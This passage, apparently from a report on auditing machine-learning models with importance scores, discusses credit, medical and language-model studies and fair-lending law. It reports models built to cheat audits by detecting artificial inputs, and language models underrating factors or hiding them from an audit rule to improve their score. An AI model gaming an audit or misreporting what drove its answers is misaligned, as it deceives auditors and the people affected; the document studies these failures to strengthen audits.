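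Averaging can increase the credit given to a feature that doesn't matter when it is nearly a copy of one that does. In a simulation where only the first of two features affected the outcome, the second received 8.9% of the credit in the averaged score when their correlation was 0.9, compared with 6.8% in a single well-tuned model. At a correlation of 0.95, its share of the averaged score rose to 17.3%.

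Averaging importance over many models can also wrongly clear a deployed model. Suppose that five columns are interchangeable and the bank's model happens to put all of their 25% importance on postcode. Models from other training runs would rely more on the other columns, so each column would average about 5% over many models. That average describes the training procedure well, but it understates the bank's use of postcode by a factor of five. Caraker and colleagues recommend recording the deployed model's own ranking beside the average, which would make such a gap visible.

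## Audits of credit, medical and language models

Auditors of a deployed model rarely have a known answer to check an importance score against, because nobody planted a cue in the model and its makers may not know what it uses. They can instead compare the score with another score, with the effect of an intervention, or with a rule fitted to the same data. Few published audits do this for realistic systems. Those audits can show that a particular score disagreed with a particular test, but not how often such scores mislead auditors.

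### Importance scores offered as evidence

Some researchers treat a long bar for race on an importance chart as evidence of discrimination. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) reproduce a chart for "Mr. Z", whom a classifier marked as likely to be arrested. Race has the longest bar, and they conclude that the classifier discriminates by race. The chart's score is designed to isolate each feature's contribution among correlated ones, so this inference is safer than one from impurity importance. The reverse inference fails, because a short bar for race on Mr. Z's chart would not show that the classifier ignores race for other people, let alone that it avoids proxies for race.

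The same review describes a lawsuit over Harvard admissions that involved a dispute about a regression coefficient, the built-in importance measure of a regression model. Harvard's research office had modelled the probability of admission and found a coefficient of −0.418 for Asian applicants who were not from low-income families, which means their odds of admission were about a third lower than those of otherwise similar applicants. The plaintiffs' expert built on this analysis. Harvard's expert added other variables, and the effect was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues consider both analyses flawed, since a coefficient establishes at best an association. The regression was also only a model of the admissions office's decisions. The court wanted to know how the admissions officers would have responded to a change in an applicant's race, but changing race in the regression only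 shows how the model's prediction changes.

In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) used the rank of a prohibited attribute to diagnose unfairness. They trained 14 kinds of classifier on four data sets, including law school admissions and hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, and ranked the features with a version of SHAP. Sex ranked high for four classifiers that performed badly, and the researchers suggest this may be the root cause. As a partial check, they flipped the recorded sex of randomly chosen people before training. For logistic regression and random forests, more flipping changed the gap in error rates between men and women on three data sets, but not on the law school data, where sex had a low rank. But they retrained every model after each change, so the check tests the training procedure more than any finished model.

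Sex ranked last for classifiers that did not receive it when making predictions. That rank is correct for the sex column, but auditors can't tell from it whether a classifier reconstructs sex from other columns. For one of these classifiers, Ghosh and colleagues used linear regressions to look for proxies for sex and found no obvious ones, although this check can miss a combination of features that together act as a proxy. They also warn that explanation tools often give conflicting results.

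Some analysts distrust the default score enough to add a second one. Neupane and Griva (2025), in *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach*, trained boosted trees to detect illegal insider trading, using 3,984 share transactions by company insiders, half of them unlawful. Because of the built-in score's known biases, they compared it with permutation importance, which they computed both before and after reducing each cluster of correlated features to one representative. The three rankings differed:

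| Ranking | Features near the top |
|---|---|
| Built-in score | return on assets, total volatility |
| Permutation importance, all features | debt-to-equity ratio, excess returns, price relative to operating earnings |
| Permutation importance, one feature per cluster | market risk, return, price relative to operating earnings, whether the trader is a director |

Neupane and Griva consider the last ranking the most reliable, partly because it fits financial theory. Nobody knows the correct ranking, so agreement with theory is weak evidence. Keeping one feature per cluster also changes the inputs, so the resulting ranking presumably describes a different model from the one that produced the built-in scores. This ranking may be the best guide to what distinguishes unlawful trades, but a regulator who wanted to know what the original model uses would still have to test that model.

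There seems to be no published count of how often auditors rely on default scores. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest figure, from 1,151 research articles that combine explanation methods with science. About 5% used explanations of a model to propose scientific hypotheses, and 70% of those used SHAP. This count covers scientific discovery, not audits, and does not include the use of built-in scores.

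### Auditing a system through a stand-in

Outside auditors often have no access to the model. They commonly collect the system's real inputs and outputs, train a stand-in model to imitate it, and explain the stand-in. Rawal and colleagues repeated such an audit of Amazon's product rankings, originally done by the news organisation The Markup. With The Markup's stand-in, a random forest, SHAP ranked "brand is Amazon" first and product reviews second. The importances changed with another random forest that used scikit-learn's default settings, although both forests predicted Amazon's choices with 69% accuracy. Three logistic regressions were about as accurate, at 69% to 72%. Amazon could therefore dispute the audit by producing an equally accurate stand-in with a more favourable importance ranking.

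Their alternative, called Rule of Thumb, needs only the recorded inputs and outputs. It fits one function fⱼ per feature so that, for any random subset J of the features,

output ≈ F(Σ (over j in J) fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

where G is the starting guess with no features known, and F converts the sum into a probability if the output is a yes-or-no decision. A feature's importance is the size of fⱼ(xⱼ), or how much learning its value should change a prediction of the system's output. On the Amazon data, this method also put "brand is Amazon" first, but it gave high importance to "sold by Amazon" too, which the stand-ins had not revealed. Without access to Amazon's system, no outsider can confirm that it uses either feature.

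An auditor should not read these scores as measures of reliance. If a lender's model uses only income, postcode will still help to predict its decisions and so receive a positive score. The scores can also miss a feature that the model uses. Rawal and colleagues altered diabetes data so that age had no correlation with the disease, then trained a model. SHAP and LIME gave age some importance, while Rule of Thumb gave it almost none. They count this as a success for Rule of Thumb because age was irrelevant to diabetes in the altered data. But SHAP and LIME respond to changes in the model's output, so the model probably did use age. If so, an auditor who relied on Rule of Thumb to check for age discrimination would have wrongly cleared the model.

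In another study, where the right answer was known, Rawal and colleagues rebuilt models that researchers had designed to cheat an audit. These models use race or gender to decide on real records but switch to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial, as many of the altered records that SHAP and LIME create do. In nine of ten experiments, SHAP or LIME ranked the prohibited attribute first in at most 5% of explanations. Rule of Thumb ranked it first in more than 89% in all ten, because it never feeds the model altered records. This is a strong reason for auditors who alter real applications to keep them realistic.

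### Explanation tools for credit-card models

The most extensive published evaluation of explanation tools for lending comes from FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, and two professors at Stanford's business school. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) summarises the results. The researchers built four models that decide on credit-card applications, ranging in complexity from a logistic regression with more than forty features to a neural network trained on several hundred. They then applied tools from seven companies: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI (FinRegLab, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). The open-source tools were SHAP, LIME and permutation importance (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2022). These did not include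 gain, so the results bear on built-in scores only indirectly.

Nobody knew the true explanation of the complex models' decisions, so FinRegLab tested three properties that don't require one:

- **Fidelity:** whether the tool identifies features that matter to the model's predictions for a given regulatory task.
- **Consistency:** whether different tools name the same features for the same model.
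- **Usability:** whether the information helps a lender or an applicant to do something, such as make the model fairer.

To test fidelity, the researchers changed the values of the features a tool had named and recorded how far the predicted risk of default moved. They compared this with the effect of changing random features, or features closely correlated with the named ones. Changing the features named by the best tools had the larger effect, but changing those named by the worst sometimes had a smaller effect than changing other features, or moved the prediction in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest for the complex models. No tool was best at every task, and although many tools based on SHAP did well, some did not, so the name of the method on an audit report is little guide to the quality of the result. FinRegLab suggests that differences in how the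 tools implement SHAP and sample the data may be responsible.

This test works well for checking the features a tool names, but is much less informative about those it leaves out. Suppose a model has 300 features and a tool correctly names ten influential ones but misses an eleventh, which is a proxy for race. The ten named features will easily beat ten random ones from the remaining 290, and the random set has only a 3% chance of including the proxy. The tool would pass, and an auditor who trusted its list would wrongly clear the proxy.

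The high-fidelity tools tended to identify more of the same features as one another than the low-fidelity tools did, but they still differed on complex models. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers combined related features, for example by treating payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as a single "delinquency" category. This supports scoring correlated features as a group. FinRegLab adds that an identified feature often represents a pattern it shares with correlated features, so an auditor should not assume that it alone drives the decisions.

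Scores for individual features also leave out how features interact. In FinRegLab's hypothetical example, late mortgage payments signal much more risk for a borrower who owes $200,000 than for one who owes $50,000. The tools can score late payments and the balance separately, but they can't directly identify the interaction, even if it acts as a proxy for race.

In the usability test, the companies listed the ten features that contributed most to differences between demographic groups. Two of the proposed remedies involved dropping some of these features and retraining the model. Blattner and colleagues found that this did not significantly improve fairness and considerably reduced accuracy. Automated searches over many alternative models reduced the disparities more, with less loss of accuracy. One search trained models to predict default with penalties of varying size for differences between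 groups.

The result shows that knowing which features drive a disparity in one model is not enough to remove it from the next. It does not show that the tools misidentified those features, because even if they were correctly identified, a model retrained without them can recover much of the lost information from the remaining columns.

FinRegLab turned from testing tools to policy in its December 2023 fact sheet on the same project. It argued that the arrival of machine learning is an opportunity to address longstanding concerns about older credit models and the rules that govern them.

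### Readable and used information in medical models

A built-in display can reveal a deceptive cue in a medical model when the display is the model's actual calculation. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that predicted which of 14,199 pneumonia patients would die. Its prediction was the sum of one curve for each feature and a term for some pairs of features, so researchers could inspect each part. One curve lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, because hospitals had treated those patients aggressively and more of them had survived. The researchers recognised the error by comparing the curve with medical knowledge. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, patients with asthma would have lost priority.

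Researchers can seldom inspect neural networks this way, so they often use a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict some property, such as a patient's sex, from the numbers inside the network. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain information about the property. That doesn't by itself show that the network uses the information, and a weaker probe result doesn't by itself show that the network relies on it less.

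Language researchers questioned this inference years ago. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) for the point that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own capacity to learn as well as on the information in the network. Elazar and colleagues (2021) developed a more direct test, which removes a property from the representation and measures the effect on the network's behaviour. As a control, they also removed random parts of the representation.

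*PhysioTRACE* applies similar reasoning to networks that process heart and brain recordings. A large network, trained in advance and left unchanged, turns each recording into a list of numbers, and a small classifier called a head uses them to diagnose the patient. Recording equipment leaves traces in the signal. If one device records mostly sick patients, the head can learn to diagnose from that device's traces, much like a network that uses a hospital tag on an X-ray.

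To measure this, the researchers train two heads on the same numbers. The exposed head learns from data in which device and diagnosis go together. The control head learns from data weighted so that they are independent. The researchers then test both heads on the same new recordings, weighted first to match the original association between device and diagnosis and then to reverse it. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The excess vulnerability is

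G = (A₁ − A₂) for the exposed head − (A₁ − A₂) for the control head

where A₁ is the AUROC under the original association and A₂ the AUROC under the reversed one. If the exposed head's score falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the control's from 0.88 to 0.87, G is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

The researchers first tried this on a case where they knew the answer. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's voltages against a reference, and software can recompute the same recording with a different reference. They trained the exposed head on data in which one reference was associated with abnormal recordings, and G was about 0.2. When they changed only a recording's reference, the exposed head reversed its decision in 44.5% of cases and the control head in 13.8%. Both heads receive the same numbers, so a probe gives the same result for both, even though the exposed head relied on the reference far more.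 A probe result therefore cannot measure how much a head relies on the information.

They then compared two networks, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, on 8,888 real heart recordings from two devices. Of the recordings from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other.

| Measurement | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's success at identifying the device (AUROC) | 0.96 | 0.90 |
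| Excess vulnerability, G | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| G after removing the device signal | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Change in ordinary AUROC after removal | −0.004 | −0.039 |

The probe identified the device more easily from ECGFounder, but the head on CLEF-Small was more than twice as vulnerable. A hospital that chose the network with the weaker probe result would have chosen the one whose diagnoses depended more on the device signal.

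The last two rows of the table come from an intervention on the representation. The researchers found the direction that best separated the devices among patients with the same diagnosis, removed it, and left both heads unchanged. On ECGFounder this eliminated 91% of the excess vulnerability, more than any of 100 random removals did. A new probe could still identify the device better than chance, so the representation retained some device information that the head hardly used. On CLEF-Small the removal caused a loss almost four times the permitted 0.01, because the same direction also carried information about the diagnosis.

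The comparison involves only two networks, and the true explanation for the heart recordings is unknown. The device is associated with when and how a recording was made and who the patients were. A head that received only age, sex and year of recording had a G of 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small's, so the networks may be using the mix of patients rather than any effect of the hardware on the signal. Reweighting recordings also differs from changing the device while holding everything else fixed, which was possible only with the brain recordings. Mussabayeva and colleagues checked that their test can give a negative result. On another pair of devices, where device and diagnosis had almost no association, G was 0.00007.

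### Language models and fields that predict nothing

An auditor can usually change the text given to a language model and observe its answer, even without access to the model's internals. Rawal and colleagues combined this method with an importance score in an audit of GPT-4.1-nano selecting résumés for information technology jobs. Race, gender and political orientation had negligible importance according to their Rule of Thumb scores. An earlier study had changed names and political orientation in otherwise identical résumés and reached the same conclusion, so the score and the intervention agree, at least for these résumés and changes.

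If changing an input changes a model's answer, the model relies on that input, but the change does not show whether the evidence justified that reliance. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured both. They gave four language models descriptions of two simulated patients and asked which patient should have priority. Each description consisted of numbers with clinical names, including proxies, whose values shifted with a group label that the models never saw. They replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, then recorded the change in the probability that the model chose that patient. To measure how much reliance the evidence justified, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same 80 labelled examples that the language models received and recorded its response to the same replacements.

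When the proxies carried no information about risk, the regression's average response was zero, while the language models' responses were between 21 and 29 percentage points. The table also shows the results when the researchers grouped the proxy values into four categories and displayed them either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes.

| Model | Original numbers | Levels 1 to 4 | Arbitrary codes |
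|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

Levels and codes carry the same information, so the difference in results must come from how that information is displayed. The models apparently treat a higher number as a sign of greater need. For DeepSeek, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An auditor who tested an application form with coded income bands could not assume that the result held for a form with numbered bands.

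The language models also adjusted very little when the proxies became informative. As the researchers raised the proxies' predictive value, the regression's response grew from zero to 23 points. The response of three language models grew by an average of only 0.05 points for each point of growth in the regression's. DeepSeek's response was 24 points when the proxies predicted nothing and 21 points when they were informative enough for the regression's response to reach 23. An auditor who looked only at the size of the response would have treated these two cases alike, although the reliance was unjustified in the first and about right in the second. Measuring accuracy would not have helped either, because it did not consistently track the changes in reliance.

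These patients were artificial, so Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital records. The model had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first, and the proxies were the patient's insurer and source of admission. Replacing these with values typical of otherwise similar patients of another race had an average effect of just 0.2 points over 1,200 pairs. With the source of admission fixed, changing the insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid moved the probability of choosing the patient by 40.3 points. The outcome rule, to which they had added a weight for Medicaid, justified only 10.4. The average alone would have seemed to justify clearing the model.

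The two tests differ in several ways, and Wu and Xiao caution that the second does not explain the near-zero result of the first. The second test does show that a field with an average effect close to zero can still strongly affect the model's output. An auditor who wants to rule out reliance on a field should therefore test specific changes to it as well as measure the average effect of many changes.

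### Asking a language model which factors mattered

A language model can also produce an importance score on request. This is even cheaper than an attention map, and the answer comes in plain words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five models to answer questions and then rate each factor in the question from 0 to 1. They checked the ratings by altering one factor at a time, three times each, and recording how often the answer changed. The accuracy of a report on m factors is

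1 − (1/m) · Σⱼ (pⱼ − Dⱼ)²

where pⱼ is the model's rating for factor j and Dⱼ is the share of alterations that changed the answer. A perfect report scores 1. The average was 0.965 on school mathematics, where the factors were numbers in the problem, but 0.709 on questions about social stereotypes and 0.458 on questions that required several facts. In the stereotype questions, the models often gave identity a lower rating than its measured effect warranted.

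One of these questions describes a job interview in which Helen did badly on the mathematics and John did well, then asks who is good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated the factors as follows.

| Factor | Model's rating | Did altering it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, including gender | 0.0 | yes |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | no |
| Context | 0.7 | no |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | yes |
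| Wording of the question | 0.1 | yes |

The squared errors are 1, 1, 0.49, 1 and 0.81, so the report scores 1 − 4.3/5 = 0.14. An auditor who accepted the report would have concluded that gender played no part in the answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as suppression of a demographic factor, but the example doesn't prove that the model used a stereotype. Their method alters identity by swapping the two people's attributes. If the names change places, Helen becomes the one who did well, so even a model with no prejudice would change its answer to "Helen". The result for behaviour is also odd, since swapping who did well should have the same effect. The rating of 0.0 was wrong by the researchers' own test, but a test for bias would need to change gender without changing the correct answer.

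Checking only the factors that a model rates highest saves auditors money, but it can reward the model for underrating a factor. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time. A truthful rating of 0.5 still carries an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.5/3 = 0.083, because the auditor compares it with the result of just three trials. A rating of 0 avoids the penalty, because the auditor never checks that factor. A simulated agent that maximised its score under such a rule falsely reported 37% of factors as irrelevant. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings made about 98% of the agent's reports truthful.

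Current language models seldom work out this strategy by themselves. When Zhang and colleagues showed the models the expected reward for each possible report, they almost always hid the factors under the first rule and reported truthfully when checks did not depend on the ratings. The models adapted much less when they had to infer the rewards from a description of the rule.

The advice also applies to other importance scores, even when there is no deliberate concealment, as with a random forest. An auditor who investigates only the features with the highest scores will miss any feature whose score is wrongly low. Auditors should therefore test prohibited attributes directly, whatever their scores, and use some of the remaining tests on features picked at random.

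## What an importance score can certify

Some legal duties concern what a model relied on, such as whether a decision depended on a prohibited attribute or which factors led to a particular refusal. Others concern whether groups received different outcomes, whatever the model used to produce them. An importance score can at best be evidence about reliance, so an auditor has to know which duty a certificate is meant to satisfy before deciding how useful the score is.

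### Legal duties as of December 2026

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against "any applicant" on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. From 1977, the regulation that implements the Act included an "effects test". A policy that never mentioned race could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed one race, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a policy whose effects were less unequal.

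The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, removed the effects test in a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act does not authorise liability for unequal effects alone. Deliberate use of a proxy remains unlawful. The new official commentary still covers neutral criteria that work as proxies if somebody "designed or applied" them intending to favour or harm people on a protected ground, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule.

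Other laws still regulate lending outcomes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the Fair Housing Act still covers the unequal effects of mortgage lending and that the rule does not alter state law. The rule therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

Courts may change these legal limits. The National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging the CFPB's rule in Washington, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a suit that two other organisations filed in Massachusetts on October 29. On the other side, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association is trying to block a state rule on unequal effects, which it says forces lenders towards race-conscious choices.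 While the law is this unsettled, a certificate that promises only "compliance with fair-lending law" is too vague to check.

American lenders must also tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and this duty concerns what the model relied on in a single case. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and bars lenders from leaving out any principal reason. According to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew two circulars about these notices in May 2025, including one on complex algorithms. The 2026 rule left the notice requirements themselves unchanged.

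A chart of average importance cannot meet this duty, because it would give every refused applicant the same reasons. One method the commentary accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. If an applicant got 20 points for length of residence, against an average of 45, and 60 points for income, against an average of 65, length of residence comes first. This works for a scorecard, which adds up points, but a random forest has no points to compare, so the lender needs another method with substantially similar results.

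New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people to obtain a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Navigating New York City's Law on Use of AI in Hiring* (2023) explains. The audit compares outcomes between groups, so a tool can do badly without using recorded sex, or do well while using it. Even a published audit may go unchecked. The State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inadequate reviews of the bias audits among the failings.

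The EU's AI Act adds a duty of transparency in Article 13, which Caraker and colleagues describe as requiring disclosure of "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They argue that unstable importance rankings among correlated features are such a circumstance. If regulators accept this reading, a company that submits an importance chart would also have to disclose the chart's known weaknesses. The Act's duties begin on different dates for different kinds of system, so the company would need to check whether this duty applies yet.

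### From a short bar to a clean certificate

All the premises in the table must hold for a low score for sex to show that the model does not rely on sex. Each premise has failed in an experiment or a worked example.

| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The score describes the model in use. | Equally accurate stand-ins for Amazon's ranking system produced different importances. |
| The score rises when reliance rises. | The gain for cough fell from 800 to 625 when the model relied on cough more. In beer reviews, the words that gave away the label got 8.6% of the attention. |
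| Scores for different features are comparable. | Impurity importance favours features with many values over two-valued ones such as recorded sex. |
| A small average effect is small for everyone. | Replacing proxies in hospital records had an average effect of 0.2 points, but one change of insurer had an effect of 40.3. |
| The feature's own score covers every route into the model. | Ten shopping habits together acted as a proxy for sex, although each scored only 2.9%. |

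An auditor who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and has no reason to think their truth is correlated, should be only 59% sure that all five are true.

Built-in scores do not always rise with reliance, and better calibration cannot fully fix this. Reliance depends only on which outputs a model gives for which inputs, but a built-in score also depends on how the model computes those outputs. In the fever and cough example, reversing the order of the splits raises the gain for cough from 625 to 1,025 without changing any prediction. Therefore, no gain threshold can correspond to a fixed amount of reliance.

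A low average importance score can also hide a decisive effect on a few people. Suppose a lender's decision tree sorts 10,000 past borrowers by income and credit history, and splits on sex in only one borderline group of 200, half of them women. In that group, 70% of the men and 40% of the women repaid, so the tree approves the men and refuses the women. Changing their recorded sex would reverse the decision for all 200, or 2% of borrowers.

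The sex split lowers impurity within the group by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. Only 2% of cases reach the split, so it contributes 0.0009 to the score. If the whole tree removes 0.3 of impurity, sex accounts for 0.3% of the total importance. Permutation importance is just as small. Shuffling recorded sex changes about 100 of the 200 decisions and makes each one 30 percentage points less likely to be correct on average, so overall accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points.

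Both numbers are correct and would pass almost any threshold, but the tree refuses 100 women whom it would have approved if they were men. Among a million similar applicants, it would refuse 10,000 such women. The Act protects "any applicant", and its wording makes no exception for rare discrimination.

If a built-in score counts splits and a feature's count is zero, the model does not rely on that feature directly, and changing it cannot change the output. This holds only if the count covers every tree in the deployed model and any back-up splits for missing values, and if the bank has not computed another column from the feature. An impurity score of zero is weaker evidence, as the two-coin example showed. In either case, the model may still rely on a proxy for the feature.

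### What a clean reading is worth

A score can fail some of these premises and still carry information. How much depends on how often it flags models that rely on the attribute, how often it flags models that don't, and how common reliance is in the first place. If r is the share of models that rely on the attribute, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

P(reliance, given a clean reading) = r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

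The table applies this to 1,000 imaginary models, of which 200 rely on the attribute. Each measure gives a false alarm for 10% of the other 800.

| | Measure that detects 60% | Measure that detects 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Models that rely on the attribute, flagged | 120 | 190 |
| Models that rely on the attribute, clean | 80 | 10 |
| Other models, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Other models, clean | 720 | 720 |
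| Chance of reliance after a clean reading | 10% | 1.4% |
| Chance of reliance after a flag | 60% | 70% |

A clean reading from the weaker measure only halves the auditor's initial suspicion, from 20% to 10%, so one in ten certificates would be a false clearance. A clean reading from the stronger measure is about seven times as reassuring, although a flag means nearly the same from either.

The chance of reliance after a clean reading also depends on the starting rate. If half of all models relied on the attribute, a clean reading from the weaker measure would leave a 31% chance of reliance. A clean reading can even raise the chance of reliance if the measure points the wrong way, as default impurity importance did in the simulation where the relevant features had the fewest values. For example, if a measure flags 5% of the models that rely on an attribute and 10% of those that don't, a clean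 reading raises the chance from 20% to 21%.

Adding a second easily computed score helps only if it fails on different models from the first. An independent measure with the same error rates would reduce the 10% to 4.7%. But impurity importance and global SHAP scores both tend to favor features with many values, and if the second score misses the same 80 models, the auditor gains nothing.

These error rates are assumptions. No one seems to have published how often impurity importance or attention weights detect a deployed model's reliance on prohibited attributes, so an auditor who quotes a probability must either measure these rates or justify an estimate.

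### Matched pairs

The most direct test of whether a model relies on an attribute is to compare its decisions on a matched pair, two versions of an application that differ only in that attribute. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) measure reliance as the share of such pairs that get two different decisions.

The number of pairs an auditor needs follows from a short calculation. If the decision changes in a share ε of all pairs, the chance that n random pairs show no change is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs about

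n = (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

pairs. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 100 × 3.0 = 300. If none of 300 random pairs changes the decision, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The borderline tree, with its rate of 2%, would have only a 0.2% chance of passing. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. No finite number of random pairs can establish a rate of exactly zero, and Yadav and colleagues accordingly give no guarantee for rates between zero and the chosen ε.

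The bound applies on average across the applications from which the auditor draws the pairs. A minority that makes up 3% of applicants will appear about nine times among 300 random applications, so the model could treat that minority quite differently without failing the test. The auditor needs 300 pairs from that group alone to get the same 1% bound for it. Extra pairs near the cut-off for approval are also worth testing, because a small penalty is most likely to change a decision there.

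If the model produces a numerical score before its yes-or-no decision, the auditor should compare the scores as well. A one-point penalty for every woman might change few decisions, but it would show up in the scores of the first pair.

To test matched pairs, an auditor needs access to the model and up to two answers per pair. Getting the answers takes little effort if a program can submit the applications, but a lot if somebody has to type them into a form. The pairs must also be plausible, so the auditor should not change only the sex on a pregnant woman's application. The test covers only what the auditor changes. If the bank has deleted the column for sex, the auditor has to change suspected proxies together, and must judge what the same person's application would have looked like had their sex been different.

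### Retraining and planted cues

An auditor can also ask the bank to remove a feature, retrain the model and compare the two versions. This takes at least one training run, and several if results vary with the random seed. It is a poor test of whether the deployed model relies on the feature, because the retrained model can use correlated features instead. The retrained model may perform well without postcode even if the deployed model refuses people because of it.

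Retraining is much better suited to the effects test, which asked whether the lender could meet its need as well by less unequal means. A retrained model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap in approval rates would show that it could. A retraining experiment can therefore be strong evidence in a dispute about outcomes even if it is weak evidence about what the model relies on.

An auditor can test the audit method itself by planting cues. The auditor trains copies of the bank's model on data altered to make them rely on recorded sex, confirms that reliance with matched pairs, and measures the share of these copies that the importance score flags at the chosen threshold. This share is the detection rate. The false alarm rate is the share flagged among copies that were trained on unaltered data and pass the matched-pair test. The probability calculation needs both rates.

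Establishing a high detection rate takes many planted models. If the true rate were 95%, the chance of flagging 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor who flags all 59 can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. With one miss, the auditor needs 93 models to make the same claim. A bank can train that many boosted-tree models, but hardly that many large language models.

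The planted effect should be as weak as the weakest one the auditor wants to catch, since a score that detects a cue deciding every case may miss one that decides only 2% of cases. The result also applies only to the cues somebody thought to plant.

### Audits that use explanations

Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Yadav and colleagues analyse a setting in which a company keeps its model secret but returns a decision and an explanation of an agreed type for each input the auditor submits. They compare how many queries an auditor needs with different types of explanation.

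Their most striking result is that one query is enough to show whether a linear model's weight for sex is zero. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The query returns a counterfactual, the closest input that would have received the opposite decision, which changes each feature in proportion to its weight. With weights of 0.8 for income, −0.6 for debt and 0 for sex, the counterfactual might raise income by 0.4, lower debt by 0.3 and leave sex unchanged. If the weight for sex were 0.08, the counterfactual would change sex by 0.04.

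The proof requires the company to search all numerical inputs, including ones that no applicant could have. Recorded sex is usually 0 or 1, so no applicant would have a value of 0.04. If the company allows only values that applicants can have, then in this example the closest counterfactual changes income and debt slightly more and leaves sex unchanged. The auditor would see no change in sex and clear a model that uses it. The one-query audit is safe for continuous features, but for a two-valued attribute the auditor has to require unrealistic counterfactuals or go back to matched pairs.

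Other explanations help less. An anchor is a range of values around an input within which the model nearly always gives the same decision. In the worst case, an auditor learns nothing from anchors beyond the decisions themselves, and the number of queries the auditor needs grows with the number of features. But Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors significantly reduced the number of queries in their experiments.

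For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the attribute on the path and, if it isn't there, changes one of the answers to explore another branch. In the toy loan tree, an applicant who earns 20,000 gets the path "income below 30,000, refuse". If the auditor raises the income to 40,000, the second query returns a path that includes the question about sex. In the worst case, the audit needs about as many queries as the tree has nodes, though the average in the experiments was considerably lower.

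This procedure stops as soon as the attribute appears on a path. That can be a false alarm, because both branches of the split may lead to the same decision. Testing a matched pair at that point shows whether it is. The guarantee also covers only a single tree. A forest of 100 trees with 1,000 nodes each has 100,000 nodes, and a split in one tree may never change the majority vote.

Yadav and colleagues also define which properties an auditor can hope to establish by querying a model. A property is testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must either both have it or both lack it. Reliance is testable in this sense but intention is not, because two lenders could use identical models even if one chose postcode to exclude a racial group and the other chose it for an innocent reason. The CFPB's new commentary makes the legality of a proxy depend on that difference,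 so auditors need design records and correspondence as well as queries.

### What an outsider can verify

These audits assume that the company answers truthfully. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked whether outsiders who collect decisions and explanations could tell if the explanations were wrong. They treated an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model for similar applicants, such as "applicants in this range of income and debt are refused". An outsider can check this rule only by finding other applicants in the range and seeing whether they were refused too.

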